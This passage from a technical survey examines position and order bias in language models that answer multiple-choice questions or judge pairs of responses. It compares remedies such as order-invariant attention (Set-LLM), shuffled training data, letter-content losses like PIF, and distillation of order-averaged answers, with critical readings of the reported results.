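For judge models, there is an exact relation between accuracy and consistency. Show each pair in both orders, and assume that one response really is better and that the judge always picks one of the two. There are then three kinds of pair. The judge is right in both orders on a share C of the pairs, which is its consistent accuracy. It is wrong in both orders on a share W. On the remaining share I, the verdict changes with the order, so exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Averaged over both orders,

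$$\text{accuracy} = C + \frac{I}{2}$$

Making a judge consistent therefore raises its accuracy only if it settles on the right response in more than half of the pairs it used to judge inconsistently. Take a judge with C = 60%, I = 20% and W = 20%, which is 70% accurate. If training removes all the inconsistency and the judge settles on the right response in half of those pairs, consistent accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but accuracy stays at 70%. A study that reports only consistent accuracy would show a gain of ten points. The relation doesn't hold if the judge can declare a tie or give an unusable reply.

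The same relation holds for two-option questions. In *Set-LLM*, for example, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on PIQA. It reached an average accuracy of 84.1% and was right in both orders on 76.8% of questions. Its answer must therefore have changed with the order on 14.7% and been wrong in both orders on 8.6%. A vote between the two orders ties only when the answer changes. Egressy and Stühmer broke ties at random, and the vote scored 84.1%, the same as asking once.

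When the two orders produce different verdicts, averaging the probabilities can do better than a vote because the more confident verdict wins. If a judge gives X a probability of 0.9 when X comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, so X wins. This raises accuracy only if the judge tends to be more confident when it is right, which seems to have been true in Liusie and colleagues' summary comparisons.

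### Settling on wrong answers

On questions with more than two options, removing order dependence can raise both accuracy and the share of stable-wrong questions, which a model answers with the same wrong content in every rotation. Ok and colleagues found that the reversal product raised average accuracy on such questions by 2.8 percentage points and the stable-wrong share by 6.2 points. PriDe, which left most flips in place, raised accuracy by 0.5 points and the stable-wrong share by 0.3.

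The share of questions answered correctly in every rotation and the share with a stable wrong answer can both rise, because a question whose answer flips usually gets some right answers and some wrong ones. Under the reversal product, a net of about 15% of questions stopped flipping. If 6.2% settled on a wrong answer, roughly 9% became right in every rotation, or about three in five of the newly stable questions.

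For about nine in ten of the new stable-wrong answers, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often across the rotations and their reversals. But before training, someone who asked such a question once had some chance of a right answer, and someone who asked it again with the options reordered might have noticed the disagreement. After training, the model gives the same wrong answer each time, so reordering the options no longer reveals a problem.

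### When the order carries information

The averaging argument assumes that order says nothing about the right answer. Some tests break this assumption. Suppose 40% of the correct answers on a four-option test are at A, and a model has to guess on 30% of the questions. If the same 40% applies to those questions, always guessing A gets 40% of them right, while a guess that ignores position gets 25%. Ignoring position therefore costs

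$$0.30 \times (0.40 - 0.25) = 0.045$$

or 4.5 points. This is a real cost on that test, but the lost points never reflected any knowledge of the subject, and they would disappear anyway if somebody shuffled the options.

Chen and colleagues analyse the general case, in which a transformation slightly changes the distribution of the data. Averaging still reduces the variance of a prediction, but it also adds a bias that depends on how much the transformed data differ from the original. Averaging helps only when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

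Reordering causes a more serious problem when it changes what the options mean. An option such as "both A and B" refers to other options by letter, so moving them can make a right answer wrong. Training a model to give the same answer in every ordering would then teach it to answer some orderings incorrectly. Such questions need to keep their original order or be left out of the training data.

### Consistency without knowledge

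Training can also remove order dependence without teaching a model to answer well. In practice, a model can end up close to the uniform probabilities mentioned in the first section. Liusie and colleagues trained a small student model on order-averaged answers, and its permutation sensitivity on RACE++ was only 0.05, but its accuracy was 26.9%, where chance is 25%.

Guda and colleagues, who train without correct answers, guard against uniform probabilities by adding a second term to their loss:

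$$\text{Loss} = B_{\log} + \lambda H$$

The first term measures how much the options' log probabilities vary across orderings. H is the entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one option has all the probability. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

The entropy term rules out uniform answers but not confident answers based on the wrong feature of the content. A model that always picked the longest option with near certainty would score almost perfectly on both terms. Preventing this requires correct answers in the training data or some way of keeping the model close to what it had already learned.

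### Attention that ignores order

A stricter test of whether removing order dependence lowers accuracy is to build a model whose output cannot depend on the order of the options. Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM does this by changing positional encoding and causal attention, the two components that make a transformer sensitive to position.

The first step is to remove both the causal mask and the positional encodings, so that every token in the prompt can attend to every other and nothing marks a token's position. The model then can't detect the order of the options, but it also loses word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

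Starting every option from the same position number then restores the word order within each option without restoring the order of the options. If the question occupies positions 0 to 5, the first word of every option is at position 6, the second at 7, and so on. The text after the options continues from a later number. The options have no letters, since letters would impose an order.

Shared positions can make it unclear which words belong together. In a set containing "Paris is great" and "London is awful", the words "great" and "awful" have the same position number, so the model can't tell which city each describes. Egressy and Stühmer therefore let each option's tokens attend to one another and to the question, but not directly to tokens in other options. They prove that the resulting model gives the same output for every ordering.

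The original weights don't suit this new arrangement, so the model needs further training. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned each model separately on four benchmarks, using LoRA: PIQA, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA (five options) and SIQA, a test of social common sense with three options. Some versions first trained on about 10,000 examples of following instructions. The results for Gemma 2B were as follows, in percent:

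| Version of Gemma 2B | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average over orderings | 84.1 | 55.2 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Ordinary, right in every ordering | 76.8 | 23.7 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary, majority vote | 84.1 | 58.9 | 78.4 | 76.1 |
| No positions or causal attention | 74.5 | 32.1 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Shared positions, no blocking | 81.2 | 51.3 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
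| Set-LLM | 84.3 | 57.8 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| Set-LLM with instruction examples | 85.8 | 65.0 | 80.2 | 76.2 |

For CommonsenseQA, the evaluation covered 24 of the 120 possible orderings. The last four versions give the same answer in every ordering, but their accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranges from 32.1% to 65.0%. Removing word order along with option order lowered accuracy substantially, while removing only option order did not. Set-LLM was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model's average on all four benchmarks, but without the instruction examples it was less accurate than the majority vote on two of them.

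Some of the improvement comes from changes other than ignoring order. A version that kept ordinary positions but let all the tokens in the prompt attend to one another scored 57.6% on ARC-Challenge, almost the same as Set-LLM's 57.8%, even though it was still highly sensitive to order. The instruction examples also helped Set-LLM much more than the ordinary model, whose ARC-Challenge accuracy rose only from 55.2% to 56.3%. Set-LLM probably needed them to adapt to its new form of attention.

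The pattern held for larger models. Egressy and Stühmer compared Set-LLM with ordinary versions of five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the instruction examples. Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 model-benchmark pairs and beat the majority vote in 16. With Llama 3.1 8B, Set-LLM exceeded the ordinary average by 0.8 points on PIQA, 1.4 on CommonsenseQA and 0.7 on SIQA. One of the losses was with Gemma 7B on CommonsenseQA, where Set-LLM scored half a point lower.

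On benchmarks other than the one used for fine-tuning, Set-LLM did best in 10 of 12 cases. All of these tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show whether the altered attention harms a model's other abilities. Set-LLM also must be given the start and end of each option, and it needs 32-bit arithmetic when answering, because rounding errors at lower precision can make the output depend slightly on order again.

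## Supervised fine-tuning: balanced data and losses that tie letters to content

Set-LLM removes order dependence by changing how a model's attention works. A simpler approach keeps the architecture and changes either the training examples or the loss. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it needs questions with known answers.

### Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the bias in place

Fine-tuning on questions whose correct answers are spread roughly evenly across the letters does not necessarily remove a model's letter preference. Xue and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 99,842 MMLU questions, with the correct letter as the only target. Afterwards, the 7B model was still 20 points more accurate when every correct answer was at A than when every correct answer was at B. The 13B model had the opposite bias, scoring 54.8% with the answers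 at A and 64.6% with the answers at B.

Newer models have the same problem. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested Torchcast 12B and Kev 9B, which their developers had fine-tuned from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to make decisions. Both models had been trained on BANKING77, where the task is to sort bank customers' requests by topic. On Banking20, a test of the same task, shuffling the options still changed 11.7% of Torchcast's answers and 7.0% of Kev's.

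General instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow many kinds of request, can strengthen or weaken the bias. *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of four Llama and Mistral models on lists of 54 to 150 options, and found that the tuned versions favoured early options more strongly. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, found that the tuned versions had a smaller first-option bias than the base versions on ARC's four-option questions.

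Fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy even while strengthening its position bias. Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that the tuned Llama-3-8B preferred early options more strongly than its base version did, but was more accurate wherever the correct option appeared. On a test with 150 options, the tuned model scored 37% and the base model 20%.

### Does an uneven answer key cause the bias?

Xue and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data. In their MMLU training set, 22.2% of the correct answers are at A, 25.8% at B, 26.9% at C and 25.1% at D. CommonsenseQA is more even, and each of its five letters has between 19.4% and 20.4% of the correct answers. The bias after fine-tuning was also smaller on CommonsenseQA. The mean change in the answer-moving test was 1.3 points for the 7B model and 2.8 for the 13B model, compared with 7.7 and 3.8 on MMLU.

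This comparison is weak evidence because the two benchmarks differ in more than their letters. The models were about 80% accurate on CommonsenseQA but less than 60% accurate on MMLU, and models generally change fewer answers on tests where they are more accurate. The direction of the bias doesn't fit either. The 7B model favoured A even though it was the rarest letter in the training data, and the 13B model, trained on the same data, did worst at A.

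Learning MMLU's imbalance also lowers a model's loss very little. A model that knows nothing about the subject has an expected log loss of 1.386 if it gives each letter a probability of 25%, and 1.384 if it matches the letter shares in the training set. Unlearning an existing preference doesn't lower the loss much either. If a model gives A 40% and the other letters 20% each whenever it has to guess, its expected loss on evenly spread answers is 1.436, only 0.05 more than with even guessing. This may partly explain why a preference from earlier training survives.

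A strong imbalance has a different effect. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) fine-tuned eight dense retrievers, which search by comparing vectors that represent queries and documents, on about 41,000 examples each. In three versions of the data, the passage that answered the query was always in the same third of the document (the first, middle or last). In a fourth version, it was equally often in each third.

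All eight models retrieved best when the evidence was in the part of the document that the training data had favoured, even though some had started with a mild bias toward a different part. GPT-2-medium scored 59% lower at its worst position than at its best after training on early evidence, but only 8% lower after balanced training. Across the models, balanced data reduced this gap by 56% to 87%, with little loss in average retrieval quality.

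Yu and colleagues suggest that the retrievers learned position as a shortcut because training rewards any feature that separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and position did so in the skewed data. Position seems to be easy to learn. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) compared three shortcuts in training sets where all three worked, and found that the answer's position was easier to learn than matching words or matching the type of answer.

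Training data can create a position bias in almost any direction, but MMLU's correct answers are probably spread too evenly across the letters to have created the biases that Xue and colleagues measured. In the retrieval experiment, position went from a perfect guide to a useless one. On MMLU, always answering C would beat random guessing by only 1.9 percentage points.

Balancing the letters can still help. In the MIT master's thesis *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, Wang (2024) found that balancing the fine-tuning data and adding more of it both raised accuracy. Models did best when the training and test data had the same distribution. If this also applies to letters, a model trained on a skewed answer key will get an inflated score on a test with the same skew, so a fair comparison needs a balanced test set.

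The imbalance may be much larger when a language model writes the training questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models write multiple-choice questions on school subjects. Llama models put the correct answer at A most often, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B and C. Nearly all the models put it at D too rarely.

Tang and colleagues measured the imbalance by adding up how far each letter's share was from 25%. The totals ranged from 0.23 for Mistral-7B to 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. MMLU's training set scored 0.056 on the same measure, so the model-written questions were 4 to 12 times as uneven. They didn't fine-tune a model on these questions, so the effect on a trained model is an inference, but the retrieval results suggest it could be considerable.

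Asking the question-writing model to spread correct answers evenly across positions worked well for larger models and reasoning models, but less well for small ones. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to sample more evenly, which made answer positions more balanced in most of them. However, one version of the training reduced the share of GPT-OSS-20B's questions that were usable from 100% to 21%. Shuffling the options with a few lines of code after the model writes them is easier and more reliable.

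### Shuffling the options

Shuffling the options evens out the correct letters and also discourages memorisation. Fine-tuning usually passes over the same questions several times, and if a question's options stay in the same order, a model can lower its loss by memorising that the answer is B. If the order changes between passes, the model has to locate the correct option each time.

The most thorough version trains on every ordering of every question's answer options, which would multiply MMLU's training set by 24 and CommonsenseQA's by 120. To keep the number of training examples the same as in the original sets, Xue and colleagues used only 1 in 24 MMLU questions (about 4,160) and 1 in 120 CommonsenseQA questions (about 75), each in all its orderings.

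Xue and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the bias, and they conclude that the bias after fine-tuning comes mainly from the training data. They chart only the bias and leave out accuracy, which is a serious omission because a model trained on 75 questions sees far less of the subject than one trained on 8,971. The experiment also can't show that an uneven spread of correct letters caused the bias, because training on all the orderings both evens out the letters and makes it useless to memorise the letter for each question.

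A cheaper version adds one randomly shuffled copy of each question to the original data. Xue and colleagues tried this on the 7B model. The mean change in the answer-moving test on MMLU was 2.7 points, compared with 7.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy was 54.3% compared with 54.6%. One extra copy per question was therefore enough to remove almost two thirds of the bias by this measure, at little or no cost in accuracy. (The equivalent for judge models is called swap augmentation.)

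Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, ran a better-controlled test of shuffling on Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters. Laya reads the question and options once and scores each option instead of writing an answer. The options have no letters, so any order dependence must come from position.

They fine-tuned Laya twice on the same 2,818 examples, once with the options in a fixed order and once with shuffling. They then tested it on 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options, which another language model had written and checked. The flip rate covers all rotations of the shorter lists and six random orderings of the 12-option ones:

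| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned, order-free layout | 0.5% | 86.0% |

About three quarters of the drop from 25.8% to 7.2% came from ordinary training, which also made the model much more accurate. Shuffling removed a further 4.2 points, more than a third of the remaining flips, and left accuracy almost unchanged. Khan and L had already spread the correct answers about equally across positions, so shuffling probably didn't reduce flips by correcting an imbalance.

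Shuffling didn't seem to help in languages where Laya performed poorly. In Arabic, where its accuracy on three-option questions was 51% after shuffled training, the flip rate was 28.6% with shuffling and 21.4% without. In Bengali, the flip rate was 19.2% with shuffling and 15.4% without. Each language had fewer than 30 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The order-free layout, which works much like Set-LLM, nearly eliminated flips with about the same accuracy. Shuffling is easier to apply to an existing model, but it only encourages the model to ignore order, and 7% of the answers to these questions still depended on order.

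### Tying letters to content

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes answering a lettered question as predicting the answer phrase and then mapping it to its symbol. If the question asks what a radiator gives off, for example, the model must work out that the answer is heat and then match "heat" to option A. Robinson and colleagues named the second step symbol binding. Xue and colleagues hypothesise that selection bias persists after fine-tuning because models are bad at this step, so a model may work out the right answer but still give the letter it is biased toward.

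They therefore tried to improve the model's binding of letters to content by changing the loss. They compared four losses, each building on the one before. At test time, every model had to answer with only a letter.

**Letter only.** This is ordinary fine-tuning. For the radiator question the target is "A", and the loss is the negative log probability of that letter:

$$L_{\text{letter}} = -\log P(\text{correct letter} \mid \text{question})$$

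Nothing in this loss mentions the content of the option, so the model has to discover the link between letters and contents by itself.

**Letter and content.** The target becomes "A: heat", and the loss averages over all T tokens of this longer answer:

$$L_{\text{both}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

After producing "A", the model must also copy out the option labelled A, which should teach it which content belongs to which letter. A drawback is that in a 20-token answer, the letter has only 1/20 of the weight in the loss, although it is the only part that counts toward the test score.

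**Reweighted letter.** The third loss restores the letter's importance by adding a term for it:

$$L_{\text{reweighted}} = L_{\text{both}} + \beta\,(1-p)^{\alpha}\,(-\log p)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. Xue and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 0.1. The factor (1 − p)^α comes from the focal loss, a method for concentrating training on hard examples. If p is 0.2, the added term is 0.103, which is more than the 0.080 that the letter contributes to the average in a 20-token answer. If p is 0.9, the added term is only 0.0001, so questions that the model already answers confidently are hardly affected.

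**Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF).** The last loss also trains the model on what not to say. For each question, Xue and colleagues draw one wrong option's content at random and pair it with a random letter. For the radiator question, the draw might give "solar" and B, which makes the negative example "B: solar". The loss for this example is

$$L_{\text{negative}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y^-_t \mid \text{question}, y^-_1,\dots,y^-_{t-1}) - \log\lambda\right)$$

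where y⁻ is the wrong pairing. The model trains on this together with the usual loss for the correct answer, "A: heat". (One formula in the paper has the sign of the negative loss reversed, but the combined objective has it as above.)

The threshold λ sets how improbable a wrong pairing has to become. Xue and colleagues tried four values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and kept the one that did best on validation questions. If λ is 0.01 and the tokens of "B: solar" have a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 0.2, the loss is log(0.2/0.01), or about 3.0. It falls to zero once the typical probability reaches 0.01. Without this threshold, the model could keep lowering its loss forever by making the wrong pairing less likely.

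### Less bias, about the same accuracy

The table shows results on MMLU. The mean change (in percentage points) and the worst letter come from the answer-moving test. The last column is the average accuracy on that test over the four letters, which shows how well a model does when the right answer is equally likely to be at any letter.

| Model and training | Mean change | Plurality agreement | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, worst letter | Accuracy, average over letters |
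|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, letter only | 7.7 | 78.9% | 54.6% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| 7B, letter and content | 4.7 | 80.5% | 53.8% | 47.7% | 53.0% |
| 7B, reweighted letter | 3.0 | 79.8% | 54.4% | 49.0% | 53.8% |
| 7B, PIF | 2.7 | 80.8% | 55.0% | 49.5% | 54.0% |
| 13B, letter only | 3.8 | 80.5% | 59.2% | 54.8% | 59.3% |
| 13B, letter and content | 5.6 | 79.8% | 58.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% |
| 13B, reweighted letter | 3.1 | 80.9% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
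| 13B, PIF | 3.0 | 81.0% | 60.0% | 56.8% | 59.4% |

PIF had the lowest mean change in both models, but the improvement was much larger in the 7B model, which had more bias to remove. Adding the content to the target without reweighting the letter helped the 7B model but raised the 13B model's mean change from 3.8 to 5.6. The 13B model's accuracy rose to 68.7% when the correct answers were at D and fell to 50.2% when they were at A. Reweighting the letter undid most of this damage, which fits the idea that the longer target had given the letter too little weight.

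PIF made accuracy more even across letters without making the models noticeably better at the questions. Xue and colleagues describe it as substantially improving accuracy, but the table doesn't really support this. Accuracy in the original order rose by 0.4 points in the 7B model and 0.8 in the 13B model, and with 14,042 test questions the standard error of a single score is already about 0.4 points. Averaged over the letters, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 54.0% in the 7B model and rose from 59.3% to 59.4% in the 13B model.

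Some of the 7B model's gain in the original order may come from how MMLU's correct answers are distributed across the letters. PIF replaced the model's preference for A with a smaller preference for D. After PIF, the model scored 49.5% with the correct answers at A and 58.4% with them at D. MMLU's test set has more correct answers at D (26.9%) than at A (22.3%), so this change of preference helps in the original order. On humanities questions, the new weakness at A slightly lowered worst-letter accuracy, from 43.3% to 42.4%.

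On CommonsenseQA, the 7B model did not improve, as its mean change stayed at 1.3 points and its accuracy went from 79.8% to 79.4%. In the 13B model, the mean change fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points and worst-letter accuracy rose from 76.2% to 79.9%. Accuracy in the original order rose from 81.5% to 82.2%, but average accuracy over the five letters barely changed, from 82.1% to 81.9%. The test has only 1,221 questions, so a score can easily be off by a point.

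PIF's effect depends heavily on the training that precedes it. The results above are for models first trained with the reweighted loss. When Xue and colleagues applied PIF directly to the original LLaMA2-7B, the mean change was 7.9 points and accuracy was 52.8%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. When they started from the letter-only model, the mean change was 3.7 points and accuracy was 54.8%.

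The PIF models had therefore been through two rounds of training, one more than the letter-only models. Xue and colleagues don't report a letter-only model with a second round, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the negative examples and how much from the extra training. Adding one shuffled copy of each question produced the same mean change of 2.7 in the 7B model, but accuracy was 0.7 points lower. Shuffling seems the better first choice, because that difference is small and the method needs no new loss, threshold or preliminary round.

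### A different way to use the wrong pairings

PIF judges each answer separately, by whether its probability is above or below a fixed threshold. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on human preferences, compares two answers instead. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(b\left[\log\frac{P(y^+)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{P(y^-)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

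where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and P_ref the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and b is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, even if both become less probable.

Xue and colleagues also trained models with DPO on the same kind of pairs, with "A: heat" preferred to "B: solar". In the 7B model, the mean change on MMLU was 5.0 points and accuracy was 54.5%, so DPO removed about half as much bias as PIF did. In the 13B model, DPO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, with a mean change of 4.9 points instead of 3.8 and accuracy of 58.4% instead of 59.2%. They argue that comparing two answers discards information when one is known to be right and the other wrong. But PIF's results varied so much with its starting point that DPO might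 also have done better with different settings.

Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, got good results from a loss that does compare answers. They fine-tuned two 7B versions of Llama 2 on MMLU with an order-free prompt format, which like Set-LLM hides the order of the options from the model. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\left(0,\; m - \left(p - \max_i n_i\right)\right)$$

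where p is the average log probability of the tokens in the correct option, and the nᵢ are the same averages for the wrong options. The loss is zero once the correct option leads the best wrong one by at least m. If m is 0.5, p is −1.0 and the best wrong option has −1.2, the lead is 0.2 and the loss is 0.3.

With the order-free format, this loss gave much higher accuracy than ordinary training, which only raises the probability of the right answer and lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. Brown and McIlroy argue that this is because ordinary training can raise the right answer's probability without separating it from a wrong answer that is almost as probable. The MMLU scores are for questions used in training, but the gains also appeared on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which the models had not trained on.

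The training did little harm to the base model's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of prediction error, rose from 12.66 to 12.76, compared with 12.81 after fine-tuning on ordinary prompts.

PIF has since become a standard point of comparison for other training methods, including the reinforcement learning of Zheng and colleagues.

### Is poor symbol binding the cause?

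To support their hypothesis, Xue and colleagues compared the letter-only models with the letter-and-content models. They measured symbol binding by plurality agreement, which is how consistently a model picks the same content across all orderings. In 11 of 12 comparisons, agreement and the mean change in the answer-moving test moved in opposite directions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because plurality agreement is itself a measure of order dependence, so the result mostly shows that two such measures tend to be correlated. A model with perfect binding but uncertain knowledge could still choose different content in different orderings, and would then score low on agreement. The paper's mathematical argument has the same limit. It shows that the bias and agreement scores for a single question are often complements, but this follows from their definitions and does not show what causes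 the bias.

Mean change and agreement also don't always improve together. In the 7B model, reweighting the letter lowered the mean change on MMLU from 4.7 to 3.0, but agreement fell from 80.5% to 79.8%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO lowered the mean change from 7.7 to 5.0, but agreement fell from 78.9% to 77.5%.

PIF's negative examples do not test binding alone either. The radiator question has 12 possible wrong pairings, from three wrong contents and four letters. Three of them, such as "C: solar", match the letters in the question but are wrong answers. The other nine attach wrong content to a letter it does not have in the question. None attaches the right content to the wrong letter, as "C: heat" would. A model with the right knowledge and poor binding would make that mistake. PIF may therefore work partly by teaching the model which contents are wrong, which is how Xue and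 colleagues explain the gain in accuracy.

The experiments without letters support the same conclusion. Laya's options have no letters, yet it changed its answer on a quarter of the questions before fine-tuning, and shuffling reduced this. Brown and McIlroy's model picks the option whose text is most probable, without needing to produce a letter, and it still benefited from a loss that lowers the probability of wrong answers. Poor binding can't explain position bias in models like these, though it could still explain some of the label bias in models that answer with a letter.

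The binding hypothesis is compatible with Xue and colleagues' other conclusion, that the bias comes from the training data. If a question's options never move, a model can learn the right letter without connecting it to any content. Shuffled copies of the question make that connection necessary, so shuffling may itself teach symbol binding. One could test this by training on negative examples such as "C: heat" and comparing the result with that of training on PIF's wrong-content examples, with the same starting weights and amount of training.

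## Training a model to match its own order-averaged answer

Training a model to give its order-averaged answer from a single ordering requires no answer key. Because order averaging usually raises accuracy, this training might make the model's answers more accurate as well as more consistent.

Liusie and colleagues compute a large model's order-averaged answers once and train a much smaller model to match them, so the target stays fixed. Guda and colleagues train a model to match its own order-averaged answers, which change during training. Training on a changing target can cause a model to drift away from what it had learned beforehand.

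### Distilling the average into a small model

The teacher's averaged probability for option o of question q is

$$\bar P(o\mid q) = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi} P_{\text{teacher}}(o\mid q,\pi)$$

where π runs over the K! orderings. The student sees the question in one random ordering, and its loss is the KL divergence of the teacher's average from the student's probabilities:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar P(\cdot\mid q)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid q,\pi)\big)$$

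The judge model from earlier gave response X a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, an average of 0.75. A student that copied these two probabilities would have a loss of 0.092 in the first order and 0.050 in the second. The loss is zero in both orders only if the student outputs 0.75 each time, so the same loss trains the student on the task and penalises order dependence.

With four options, the teacher has to answer each training question 24 times, once per ordering. For 30,000 training questions that is 720,000 queries, as many as order averaging would need to answer 30,000 questions after deployment. Beyond about that number, the student needs fewer queries in total. Using only rotations of the options would cut the 24 queries per question to four. Zheng and colleagues found that any set of orderings that puts every option under every letter once gives similar results,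 so the choice of the four orderings probably matters little.

For commercial models that return only text, Liusie and colleagues draw a random ordering, have the teacher answer, and repeat this N times per question. The student's loss is the average of −log P(answer) over the sampled answers. This works because the KL divergence above equals the expected value of this loss plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. The method wouldn't work if the two sets of probabilities in the divergence were swapped, because it would then need the logarithm of the teacher's average, which samples don't provide directly.

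On RACE++, the benefit of more samples levelled off at 32 per question. The targets are still rough at that point, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points for an option whose true average is 50%. The student seems to smooth out this noise over thousands of questions. With only a few samples per question, a student could be more accurate than a majority vote over the teacher's samples.

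### Students that correct one biased answer

A small model may be unable to do the task alone, so Liusie and colleagues also trained error-correcting students. Their input is the question, the options in one ordering, and an answer sampled from the large teacher model for that ordering, added to the end of the prompt as, for example, "Prediction: A". The students are still trained to match the teacher's average over orderings.

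Such a student can learn when the large model's predictions are less reliable. If the large model predicts A too often, for example, a prediction of A is weaker evidence than a prediction of C, and the student can give more weight to the text. Every question still needs one query to the large model, plus a pass through the student that takes little compute. This takes far less compute than 24 queries, but saves none compared with querying the large model once.

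### How well the students did

The students were RoBERTa and DeBERTa models with about 110 or 330 million parameters. Unlike chat models, these read a whole text at once and score the options without writing anything. The teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B for RACE++ and FlanT5-11B for SummEval, where the task is to say which of two summaries is better in coherence, consistency with the source, fluency or relevance. The table gives accuracy in percent, with permutation sensitivity in brackets (zero means that order has no effect):

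| Task | Teacher, asked once | Teacher, averaged | DeBERTa-large, distilled | DeBERTa-large, error-correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 61.2 (0.67) | 68.3 (0) | 47.9 (0.11) | 68.1 (0.25) |
| Coherence | 61.6 (0.42) | 68.9 (0) | 65.1 (0.04) | 66.1 (0.03) |
| Consistency | 70.5 (0.38) | 79.7 (0) | 71.5 (0.04) | 70.9 (0.02) |
| Fluency | 55.6 (0.44) | 61.4 (0) | 64.9 (0.03) | 64.8 (0.03) |
| Relevance | 62.8 (0.39) | 67.0 (0) | 63.2 (0.03) | 63.3 (0.04) |

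On the summary tasks, a distilled student with about a thirtieth of the teacher's parameters lost nearly all of its order dependence and was at least slightly more accurate than the teacher was when asked once. It kept between about a tenth of the gain from averaging, for consistency and relevance, and about half, for coherence. Giving the student one of the teacher's answers made little difference.

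The results were different on RACE++, where the distilled student scored only 47.9%. The error-correcting student almost matched the averaged teacher, even though only 58.4% of the sampled answers it received were right. It still depended on order (0.25), as expected, since the answer it was given also changed with the order.

Liusie and colleagues conclude that the distilled students weren't powerful enough for RACE++, but the results in their appendix suggest that some training runs may have failed instead. DeBERTa's 47.9% is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 21.0 points. Two runs at 26.9% and two at 68.9% would give exactly these figures. The distilled RoBERTa-large scored 26.9% in every run, so this is probably the score of a failed run. If so, half the DeBERTa runs failed to learn the task and the other half matched the averaged teacher on their own.

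Similarly, the older BERT-base reached 45.6% when distilled, while RoBERTa-base, which is the same size and generally stronger, stayed at 26.7%. So the sampled answer may help mainly by giving the student something easy to learn from at the beginning. Plain distillation might have worked on RACE++ with a better learning rate or a few more attempts. That would be a much better result, since a distilled student doesn't need the large model.

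The training data must also match the task. Liusie and colleagues trained and tested each student on the same kind of question. About 2,000 pairs were enough for summary coherence, but the error-correcting DeBERTa-large needed 30,000 questions to match the averaged teacher on RACE++. The loss doesn't use correct answers, but the full procedure does, because they kept the version of each student with the best accuracy on validation questions.

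*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* studies learned shortcuts other than answer-order bias, in language inference and image classification. It reports that distillation passes on a teacher's resistance to bias most effectively when the teacher and student are similar in size. That would favour using the same model as both.

### A consistency loss without a fixed teacher

Guda and colleagues do this by adding a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, to the attention matrices of three models with about 3 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama3.2-3B and Phi-2. Users can remove the adapter for tasks other than multiple-choice questions.

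Each round of training uses 64 random questions. The model answers each one in up to 24 orderings, and the loss measures how far the log probabilities stray from the log of their average:

$$B_{\log} = \sum_{\pi}\sum_{i}\Big(\log P(o_i\mid q,\pi) - \log \bar P(o_i\mid q)\Big)^2$$

This is close to the Permutation Bias Metric, but the logarithm puts most of the weight on options to which the model assigns low probability. In the judge example, the probabilities of X and Y have the same variance, but in the log version X contributes 0.08 and Y contributes 1.06, because Y's change from 0.1 to 0.4 is fourfold. Guda and colleagues chose logarithms to get a stronger training signal.

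This loss does not depend on the original model's answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 in every ordering minimizes the loss, because each term is log(0.25/0.25), which is zero. Guda and colleagues include the entropy term described earlier, with a weight of 0.1, to prevent this.

Applied to the judge, the two terms give the following values, averaged over the two orders:

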